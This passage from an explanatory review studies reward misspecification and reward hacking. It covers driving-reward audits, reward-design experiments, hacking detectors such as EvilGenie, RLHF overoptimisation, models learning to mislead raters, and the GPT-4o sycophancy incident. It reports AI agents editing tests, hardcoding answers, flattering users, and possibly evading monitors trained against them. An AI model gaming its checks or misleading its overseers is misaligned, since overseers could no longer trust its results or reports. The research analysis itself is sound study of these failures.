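A designer who notices something wrong will naturally adjust the reward, train again and stop once the agent behaves as intended. This removes only the faults that one agent found during its training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final agent for longer than the ones they tested, which would mean that optimisation pressure on the reward is greatest after the checking is over. They found no catastrophic exploits in published work on self-driving cars, and suggest that designers had probably caught any and changed the reward to prevent them. The absence of visible exploits is therefore weak evidence that a reward is right.

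Nearly everyone designs rewards by this kind of trial and error. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their driving rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had used it for their most recent reward function.

### An audit of rewards for self-driving cars

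Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, mostly from leading conferences and journals. They examined 10 closely and wrote to the authors for missing details. Only one of the 10 papers fully described its reward function, discount rate, time step length and conditions for ending a drive.

They checked the rewards for eight kinds of problem. Four are definite faults: unsafe shaping, rankings that people would reject, too much tolerance of risk, and loopholes that a trained agent has found. The other four are warning signs, such as a missing attribute, or two attributes that count the same outcome.

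The most common fault was shaping, which means rewarding a way of driving instead of its outcome. At least 13 of the 19 papers did this. They rewarded staying near the centre of the lane or overtaking, for example, or penalised changing lanes. Each is a reasonable rule of thumb that fails in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

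Knox and colleagues studied 10 papers closely, and eight of them used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward, and only two acknowledged using it. Only three reported the return that their trained cars earned, and most compared the cars on other measures. If a car crashes often and its return isn't reported, a reader can't tell whether the reward encouraged crashing or the algorithm failed to maximise a good reward. The researchers couldn't tell either, unless they calculated the return for a better drive and compared it with the car's.

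### Comparing a crash with a parked car

One of the checks needs no trained agent. It compares two cases. In one, the car drives well until it is halfway to its destination and then crashes. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the car to stay parked.

Suppose a car on a 1 km journey earns 100 points for each kilometre of progress and loses 20 for a collision. A car that stays parked earns 0. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 for progress and loses 20, for a total of 30. The crash scores higher than staying parked, even though the designer included a penalty for crashing and may have thought it solved the problem.

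Knox and colleagues could do this calculation for nine of the 10 reward functions, and seven ranked the crash higher. The other two passed this check but failed a stricter version, which measures how much crash risk is acceptable under the reward function.

Raising the penalty in the example to 60 gives the crash a return of −10, so the reward now passes the simple check. To find how much risk it accepts, let $p$ be the probability that a drive succeeds, and find the value at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

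$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

With returns of 0, 100 and −10, $p$ is 1/11. A car that crashed on 10 of every 11 journeys would earn as much as one that stayed parked, and one that crashed slightly less often would earn more. Over those 11 journeys it would travel 6 km and crash 10 times, or once every 0.6 km, which is the distance it must drive to earn back the 60 points it loses in a crash. The penalty would have to be 10 million points to favour staying parked unless the car can average 100,000 km between crashes.

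Knox and colleagues compared the nine published rewards with crash estimates for human drivers. By their estimate, even under the strictest reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States and still count as acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing video game, and they say real-world standards should not apply to it.

A completed journey normally earns more reward than half a journey and a collision, so a car that can drive safely is rewarded for doing so. These results therefore don't mean that the rewards teach cars to crash on purpose. The wrong ranking matters when the car can't drive safely, because the designer would then want it to stay parked, but setting off earns more reward. Researchers trying to get a simulated car to drive at all are unlikely to look for this problem.

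One argument for a small crash penalty is that a car that is still learning crashes constantly, and it could learn never to move if each crash lost it 10 million points. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start training with a small penalty and raise it gradually to its true value as the car improves, so that the final reward ranks the drives correctly.

The crash check detects a wrong objective without needing a complete true reward, because one confident human judgement about two drives is enough to expose a fault. Its weakness is that someone has to think of the two drives to compare.

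### Thirty experts and four numbers

The audit examined finished rewards. To observe people designing them, Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a very small task. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can't eat while it is thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible.

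The participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and a reward made up of only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One correct choice was to give 1 point for each step when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. Every algorithm on offer could learn from this reward, but 97% of the participants added shaping.

The rewards had to work wherever the food and water were. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards (83%) had a best policy that did as well as the intended one. When they were as far apart as possible, only 14 did (47%). The other 16 participants had written a reward for a different task. Participants trained each agent on one random layout and tried about four reward functions on average, so they could easily finish without seeing a layout in which their reward failed.

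Booth and colleagues recorded what the participants said as they worked and found a common cause. Most of them (83%) ranked the four states by how good each one was and chose numbers to match, whereas a reinforcement learning agent maximises the total over time. Only 30% mentioned anything about how reward accumulates. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, and that relieving thirst mattered more than relieving hunger:

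| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1 | 0.3 |
| **Not hungry** | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking of states looks sensible. For a rough calculation, suppose that the food and water are nine steps apart, the greatest distance in the smaller of the study's two grids. At the food, the agent eats for about 10 steps before it becomes thirsty, which earns about 10 points. It then walks nine steps to the water while hungry and thirsty, at −1 each, and nine steps back while only hungry, at 0.3 each. Even if it doesn't become thirsty again on the way back, it has earned 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. An agent that stays at the water gets 0.3 on about nine steps out of 10 and −1 on the other, an average of 0.17.

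The participants had an hour, less time than people have when designing a reward for a real project. But their task was far simpler than most real ones, with a known goal and only four numbers to set.

The study also tested whether people fit a reward to the agent they are training. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant discarded a reward under which a standard agent averaged about 28 well-fed steps per 200-step run, and submitted one under which it averaged 0.2. Booth and colleagues did not compare the rewards under each participant's own algorithm and settings, so some of the 15 may simply have chosen badly.

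Their computer experiments give cleaner evidence. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for the same task and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. They then changed the discount rate from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The rankings also showed little or no correlation in most comparisons between different learning algorithms.

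This kind of overfitting differs from semantic misalignment, because even a correct reward can be hard to learn from. But it means a designer can't reliably judge a reward by watching one agent, since the agent's behaviour also depends on the algorithm. The agent may behave well only because the algorithm has failed to find what the reward really favours, or behave badly even though the reward is fine.

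### Scoring a reward against a person's preferences

Knox and colleagues' crash check gives a yes or no for one pair of drives. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extend the idea to a score for a whole set of comparisons, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person says which of two behaviours is better, for many pairs, and the score measures how often the reward's returns agree:

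$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement. Adding the harmless kind of shaping described in the opening section doesn't change the score, provided that the behaviours in each pair start from the same situations.

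Their example is again a car. A successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The fourth option is a policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes the other 10%, so its average return is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$. The reward therefore ranks this risky policy above staying parked, whereas most people would rank it below. The reward orders the other five of the six pairs correctly, so the score is $(5-1)/6$, about 0.67.

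The reward in this example passes the simple crash check, and the fault appears only because the set includes a gamble. The score also gives every disagreement the same weight. This reward accepts a crash on one drive in 10, but a reward whose only mistake was preferring a slightly slower route would also score 0.67. Designers should therefore look at which pairs disagree as well as the total.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of ready-made rewards for the hungry agent. Without the score, they picked the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. With the score, they were right 93% of the time, and 95% when they also had a chart of the disagreements. The participants believed that a domain expert had ranked 12 example runs, but the ranking came from the task's own measure of success, so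 the score was based on an unusually reliable statement of the intent.

A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used real human judgements and a harder task. Eleven other practitioners set eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft on a pad. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips. All participants could see the return their weights gave each clip, and one group also saw the overall score. Agents trained on that group's final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other group.

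The difference was statistically significant, but the groups had only six and five people. The average of 20% has a standard error of 20 points, which is what we would see if one of the five rewards had trained a reliable lander and the other four had trained landers that never reached the pad. Even with the score, people changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it.

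Like the crash check, the score can reveal a wrong objective only for behaviours in the set. The 2025 paper warns that if all the examples come from one part of the task, the score may miss faults elsewhere. It recommends collecting varied runs from agents partly trained on different rewards. It also warns that if people's stated preferences don't match what they want, the score will mislead the designer.

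### Detectors that watch the trained agent

Other methods inspect an agent's behavior after training. Most of them check for known exploits, which are actions that people have already classified as cheating, such as editing the tests. An agent trained on a wrong objective may not use any of these exploits. For example, the StarCraft agents that let enemy shields regrow were playing within the rules of the game.

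Pan and colleagues tried a detector that needs no list of exploits. It compares an unknown policy with a *trusted policy*, which people have checked and found acceptable though not especially good. The detector runs the unknown policy, regularly measures how differently the trusted policy would have acted in the same situation, and flags the unknown policy if the differences are large.

They compared three ways of measuring these differences. The table shows the percent chance that each scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

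| Fault in the proxy | Average difference (Jensen–Shannon) | Average difference (Hellinger) | Range of differences (Hellinger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway: lane changes or acceleration weighted too lightly | 81.0 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| Motorway: speed measured only near the junction | 74.6 | 74.6 | 57.1 |
| Motorway: speed in place of journey time | 52.7 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
| Bottleneck: lane changes or acceleration weighted too lightly | 88.9 | 88.9 | 74.1 |
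| Pandemic: political cost left out | 45.2 | 59.5 | 88.1 |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies, so the individual figures are imprecise. The Jensen–Shannon average was best or tied for best on three tasks but worse than guessing on the pandemic task, where the range of differences did very well. A designer without labelled examples of bad policies would not know which of the two to use.

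The method detects changes in behaviour. A known exploit or a wrong objective could cause such a change, but a change alone doesn't establish either. AlphaGo's shoulder hit, for example, would have looked very different from a trusted amateur's play. People still have to judge whether the flagged behaviour is what they want. Agents may also learn to evade a monitor if developers train them against it.

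In a larger trial, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combined six detectors and tested them in 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. Three experts labelled 2,156 runs. About 78% of the runs the combined system flagged were actual reward hacking, and it found about 82% of all cases.

Two of the six detectors compare the proxy with the true objective. One flags a run if the ratio between the two rewards moves away from its normal value, and the other does so if their correlation drops by more than 0.5. A panel of five specialists proposed definitions of the true objectives and revised them over three rounds until they agreed. These detectors therefore require someone to have already defined the true objective, which is the hard part. A designer who has a measurable true objective could plot it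 next to the proxy and see the gap.

The other four need less and look for strange patterns in the reward signal, unusual sequences of actions, implausibly high or low scores, and interference with the code that calculates the reward. They are better at catching bugs and tampering than at catching a wrong objective. The CoastRunners boat's score, for example, was not far enough above human scores to look impossible.

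### Judges and hidden tests for programming agents

Automatic detection works best in programming. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 difficult programming problems and made cheating easy by letting them read and edit both the file of test cases and the program that ran them. They compared three detectors. The first checked whether the agent had changed the test files. The second ran up to 10 tests hidden from the agent. The third used a language model to read the problem and the submitted program and judge whether the program was an honest attempt.

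The language-model judges did well on problems with clear instructions. GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case of cheating, and some older models made no errors. With unclear problems included, GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 1% of the honest submissions and missed 2 of the 12 confirmed cases. These rates are uncertain, partly because there were few cases and partly because people reviewed mainly the submissions that some detector had flagged, so cheating that every method missed would not appear in the figures. Gabor and colleagues note that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found the same miss rate on more complex tasks but a higher false-alarm rate of 4.6%.

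The hidden tests added little. Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one, as we would expect from a program that had memorised the visible answers. Seven of these were cheats, three were partial solutions that worked only for some inputs, and the other four were genuine attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three more partial solutions, all from one agent, passed every visible and hidden test because the benchmark's tests covered too few kinds of input. Some agents memorised only a few answers and failed even the visible tests, so we would have missed these cases if we had searched only successful programs.

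Using a large language model to judge every run is expensive. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a 14-million-parameter network on a laptop to detect reward hacking by agents working at a computer terminal. With its threshold set to flag 5% of honest runs, the network caught 83% of the hacks, compared with 71% for a language-model judge on the same data. The researchers estimate that the network costs about 10,000 times less per run.

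At that threshold, false alarms would still be a problem when hacking is rare. If 100 runs in 10,000 involved hacking, the network would catch 83 of them but also flag 495 runs without hacking, so only about one alarm in seven would be correct.

The network also depends heavily on the agent's written reasoning. When Belenky and colleagues removed the reasoning and left only the commands and their output, the network caught 9% of the hacks. A network trained from the start without the reasoning caught 23%. It was best at spotting agents that searched for the program checking their work, and it missed hacks that began with ordinary browsing of files.

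The way the examples were made may have helped the full network. The agents behind the hacks had instructions to cheat, and another model then rewrote their messages to remove references to those instructions. The honest runs apparently kept their original wording, so the network may have partly learned to recognize the style of the rewriting. It could perform worse on agents that cheat without instructions.

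Both the judges and the small network check for known exploits. In *EvilGenie*, the judge's instructions listed reading the test file, storing expected answers, and changing the tests. But in nine of the 154 problems, the tests themselves were wrong. Some accepted only one of several valid answers, and others contradicted the problem's instructions. An agent could solve such a problem correctly and still fail, or might have to ignore the instructions to pass.

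Both of GPT-5's misses came from a problem with an incorrect test. The agents had written programs to satisfy that test instead of the instructions, and GPT-5, which had not seen the tests, took this for an honest mistake. People had trouble with these problems too. In two other cases, an agent calculated the right answer and then hardcoded the number of decimal places the tests expected. GPT-5 called this cheating and the reviewers disagreed, but Gabor and colleagues accept that either view is reasonable.

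GPT-5 was nevertheless useful for finding the wrong objectives themselves. Before the experiment, Gabor and colleagues used it to screen the problems for tests that did not match the instructions, and it found seven of the nine mismatches. People found the other two only when they reviewed what the agents had done. The screening was possible because each problem came with a written statement of the task, separate from the tests that supplied the score. Screening the StarCraft reward in the same way would have required a written statement that the agents were supposed to win.

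## Rewards learned from human judgement

Many tasks have no written statement to check a reward against, but people can often tell whether an agent has done what they wanted. Researchers have tried inferring the reward from people's judgements instead of writing it by hand, as Clark and Amodei suggested for the racing boat, so that nobody has to list every condition in advance. But the agent then trains on an estimate of what people approve of, which can be wrong, and people can approve of things they don't want.

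### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used human judgements to train simulated robots and Atari players. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network, the *reward model*, learned to predict these choices. Meanwhile, the agent trained on the reward model's output, and its new behaviour supplied new clips to compare.

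To turn choices into numbers, they used the *Bradley–Terry model*. Let $\hat r(\sigma)$ be the total reward that the network gives to clip $\sigma$. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

$$\hat P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{\hat r(\sigma_1)}}{e^{\hat r(\sigma_1)} + e^{\hat r(\sigma_2)}}$$

Two clips with equal totals each have a 50% chance. A lead of 1 point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88%. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way. Training adjusts the network to minimise

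$$-\sum \log \hat P(\text{chosen clip} \succ \text{rejected clip})$$

If the network gave a clip an 88% chance of being chosen, the comparison adds 0.13 to the sum when the person chose that clip and 2.13 when they chose the other. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, because people make some mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

The method worked well on tasks that are easy to judge but hard to describe. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Researchers at OpenAI spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and it produced a less elegant backflip. On robot tasks where the true reward was known, 700 comparisons gave nearly the same performance as training on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed.

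Each step can introduce errors. People judge only what a clip shows them. The reward model puts all their choices on one scale, so if half the raters prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, it may learn that length doesn't matter, even though it matters to both groups. The agent then learns behaviour unlike anything in the earlier clips, and the reward model has to extrapolate from people's earlier judgements to score it.

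Christiano and colleagues saw this last problem when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, so an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the same rally going endlessly. Asking for comparisons throughout training helps, because people see the endless rally and can rate it lower.

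In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead blocked the camera's view of it, and the raters approved because the hand appeared to be holding the object. More comparisons of the same kind would not have helped. The mismatch was between what the raters approved of and what they wanted, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would still have rewarded the illusion. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

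A learned reward can fail because the reward model mispredicts people's judgements, or because those judgements do not match the intended task. A more accurate reward model helps only with the first problem.

### How far training can push a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage from mispredictions. Having people judge enough outputs would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements of pairs of responses. They then optimised language models against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

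They optimised in two ways. One was ordinary reinforcement learning. The other, *best-of-n sampling*, generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far the result had moved from the original model as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence between the two models' output probabilities. The gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

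The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the gold score improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly its curve later bends down. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling. The gold score peaks at 1 when $d$ is 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 responses. Choosing from 22,000 responses lowers the score to 0.75, and choosing from 24 million lowers it to zero, which is no better than taking the first response. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

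Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because of responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model might keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps. If the proxy were just the gold score plus well-behaved noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but would never fall.

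Larger reward models were harder to exploit. For best-of-n sampling, both constants changed smoothly with the reward model's size, and for reinforcement learning, a smaller $\beta$ accounted for most of the improvement. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than guessing.

Making the trained model larger had less effect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. This differs from Pan and colleagues' traffic simulator, where larger networks learned a harmful strategy that smaller ones did not. Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, and they warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

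Adding a KL penalty did no better than stopping training early. The researchers say this result may depend on their training settings. They did not test the penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed for correlated proxies, which is applied to visit frequencies.

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, but the problem remains. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve Gao found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline.

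Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In a simplified model, they prove that with $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$, the average gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the true reward between responses and $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model can't raise this limit, and it risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The logarithm grows very slowly. If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

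Their experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and much smaller proxies. The best gold score grew about as slowly as predicted. The data clearly ruled out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but for the smallest proxy they could not distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. Real reward models depend on similarities between responses, but the proof assumes that each response's true reward is independent of the others, so comparing some responses gives no information about others, however similar.

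In all these experiments except the one with GPT-4's verdicts, the gold model's judgement is correct by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that the experiments therefore don't capture any mismatch between what raters choose and what people intend. If the gold model had rewarded the robot hand's illusion, the gold score would have risen as the hand got better at producing it.

### When the raters approve of wrong answers

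To measure that mismatch, researchers need real raters and tasks with known answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used both in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In one task, a language model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Raters had 3 minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and 10 minutes to judge each program.

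To train the model to answer questions about passages, Wen and colleagues used one of two reward models. One had learned from general preferences between chatbot answers, and the other from people's judgements of arguments about similar passages. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for code, so they imitated how people check code. Raters in a pilot study had mostly written two or three simple tests, so a program earned reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

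Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but people approved of them more often. The last two columns below cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
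| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters seemed to try at least as hard with the trained model as with the original. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test the raters wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, correctness improved and the wrong outputs misled people much less. This is good evidence that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

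It is much less certain that this was the kind of reward developers normally use. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the question task and found that the reward models never saw the passage, while the model in training saw only a small part of it. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. When they reran the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

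They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but withheld the same text as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore accounts for most of the lost accuracy, but other changes to the setup were enough to stop accuracy from falling.

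Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the limit on what the reward model saw was part of the design, since the human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help and that the paper doesn't mention the restriction, which they regard as a bug. As with the overturned brick, only a description of what the reward model was supposed to see could settle this.

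A reward model that can't see the passage can judge an argument only by whether it sounds right. The question task is therefore good evidence of what training does with such a reward, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces one. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the training for the task-specific reward model, or the training for the programming task. The programming result has fewer known flaws, but about a third of its problem descriptions were also cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that was hard to check.

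### A flattering update to GPT-4o

A similar problem arose in a widely used product. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version the next day.

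OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

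Unlike the robot hand's raters, the users who pressed thumbs-up may not have been fooled. Someone who enjoys hearing that their anger is justified may press it sincerely. Because the button recorded only whether users liked an answer, a reward model that predicted every press perfectly would still have rewarded flattery, even though OpenAI also cared about how answers affected users.

The checks before release had the same weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. The automatic evaluations also looked good, but none of the ones required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

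OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. This guidance did not help because neither the release tests nor the balance of rewards enforced it.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update changed several things at once, including how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. To measure how much the thumbs signal contributed, someone would have to train the same update without that signal.

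### Treating the written reward as evidence

A reward function that a designer has already written is also a source of human judgement. Inverse reward design, a method from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treats that function as evidence of the designer's intent in the situations the designer considered, and the agent doesn't assume that the function is right in all other situations.

The key assumption, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) puts it, is that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. In symbols,

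$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto e^{\,\beta J^*(\tilde r)}$$

where $\tilde r$ is the written reward, $r^*$ is a candidate for the true reward, and $J^*(\tilde r)$ is the true return that the agent earns in training if it follows the written reward. A larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each candidate.

Suppose a robot has to reach a target and loses 1 point for each step. On the training map, it can take a six-step path over dirt or a four-step shortcut with two steps on grass. The designer writes a reward that subtracts 2 extra points for each step on grass and nothing extra for lava, which does not appear on the training map.

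With this reward, the dirt path earns −6 and the shortcut −8, so the robot takes the dirt path. Before reading the reward, the robot assigns equal probability to a true extra penalty of 0 or 2 for grass, and of 0 or 3 for lava. The designer could have written any of these four combinations of penalties, and $\beta$ is 1.

| True extra cost of grass | True extra cost of lava | Probability before | Chance of writing this reward | Probability after |
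|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 25% | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 0 | 25% | 44% | 44% |
| 0 | 3 | 25% | 6% | 6% |
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 6% | 6% |

If grass really carries an extra penalty of 2, the dirt path is 2 points better than the shortcut, so the designer is more likely to write a reward that leads to it. If grass carries no extra penalty, the dirt path is 2 points worse. After reading the reward, the robot therefore assigns an 88% probability to grass carrying the penalty. A robot that took the reward literally would treat lava as certainly harmless, but this one still assigns a 50% probability to lava being harmful, because what the designer wrote about lava made no difference on a map without lava.

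On a new map, the robot can take a shortcut of four steps, one of them on lava, or a dirt path of six steps. Under the literal reward, the shortcut scores −4 and the dirt path −6, so the robot takes the shortcut. Averaged over the robot's beliefs about lava, the shortcut scores −5.5, so a robot that maximises average reward still crosses the lava. In the worst case the shortcut scores −7, so a robot that maximises worst-case reward takes the dirt path. Uncertainty about lava changes the robot's route here only if the robot is also cautious. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to be cautious, such as maximising the worst-case reward of each state or of a whole route.

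Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a grid called Lavaland, with a reward designed for a map without lava. Their cautious robot avoided lava on the new map, even in versions where the reward had no way to identify lava and the robot had to work from raw observations.

The same caution would keep the robot off a new bridge. It also depends on the robot's starting beliefs, since a robot whose beliefs ruled out lava being harmful would walk into it. The method also assumes that the written reward works in training, but five of the 30 experts in Booth and colleagues' study wrote rewards that failed even in the easy layouts.

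Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes that an agent give less weight to a reward when its own value estimates disagree or when human raters do. This reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simulations, where the raters were also simulated. The method assumes that large errors in the reward come with large disagreement. That assumption would fail for the robot hand that only appeared to grasp the object, because everyone watching through the same camera could agree that the grasp was real.

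### Graders that can read an instruction

Language models can now grade answers. Developers may give the model a *rubric*, a written list of what a good answer should do, and add up the points for each item. The model can also work from the instruction alone and judge whether an answer does what the instruction means.

This addresses some of the earlier failures. OpenAI's researchers wanted summaries that did more than copy the source but had not told their raters so, and a rubric could include that requirement. A judge given the Model Spec could mark down flattery even if users liked it. A judge might also penalize a boat for circling in a lagoon instead of racing, even without an instruction to do so. These graders weaken premise 1 of the argument, that intent is richer than the reward, because they can supply some of the conditions that designers leave unstated.

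But a judge can't use information it doesn't have. Wen and colleagues' reward models for the question task were language models, and they couldn't check an answer against a passage they weren't given. A judge given the same camera view of the robot hand would see no more than the raters did.

When a model replaces human judges, training also relies on that model's approximation of what people value. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that the reward then inherits the judge's blind spots and biases, which the model being trained can learn to exploit. It lists language-model judges and rubric grading among the targets of reward hacking, with concealed errors and selective compliance as typical tactics. The list gives no rates, so it doesn't show whether models exploit these graders less than they exploit ordinary reward models.

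A direct test would train copies of one model against a rubric, a language-model judge and an ordinary reward model, under the same optimisation pressure, and have well-informed people check the results. Gao, Wen, Chandna and their colleagues did not make this comparison, but their experiments suggest that capability and information both matter, since larger reward models remained more reliable under optimisation and accuracy rose when the models could see the whole passage.

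A judge's success at detecting cheating is weaker evidence that it would provide a reliable reward. In *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 caught most of the cheating, but the agents had not been trained against it. When a judge supplies the reward, training favours the kinds of cheating that the judge misses.

### Two proposals about what a single score loses

Two proposals from 2026 trace these failures to the reduction of many human concerns to one number. The first, in April, was the *proxy compression hypothesis* from *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. It represents what people care about as a set of features $z$, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, and the grader's score as

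$$e(x,y) = C(z;x,y)$$

where $C$ compresses the features into a score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. Different responses can then receive the same score. A valid proof and an invented one may both earn full marks from a grader that checks only the final answer. According to the hypothesis, reward hacking comes from this compression, from optimisation that seeks out the resulting blind spots, and from graders and models adapting to each other in ways that preserve them.

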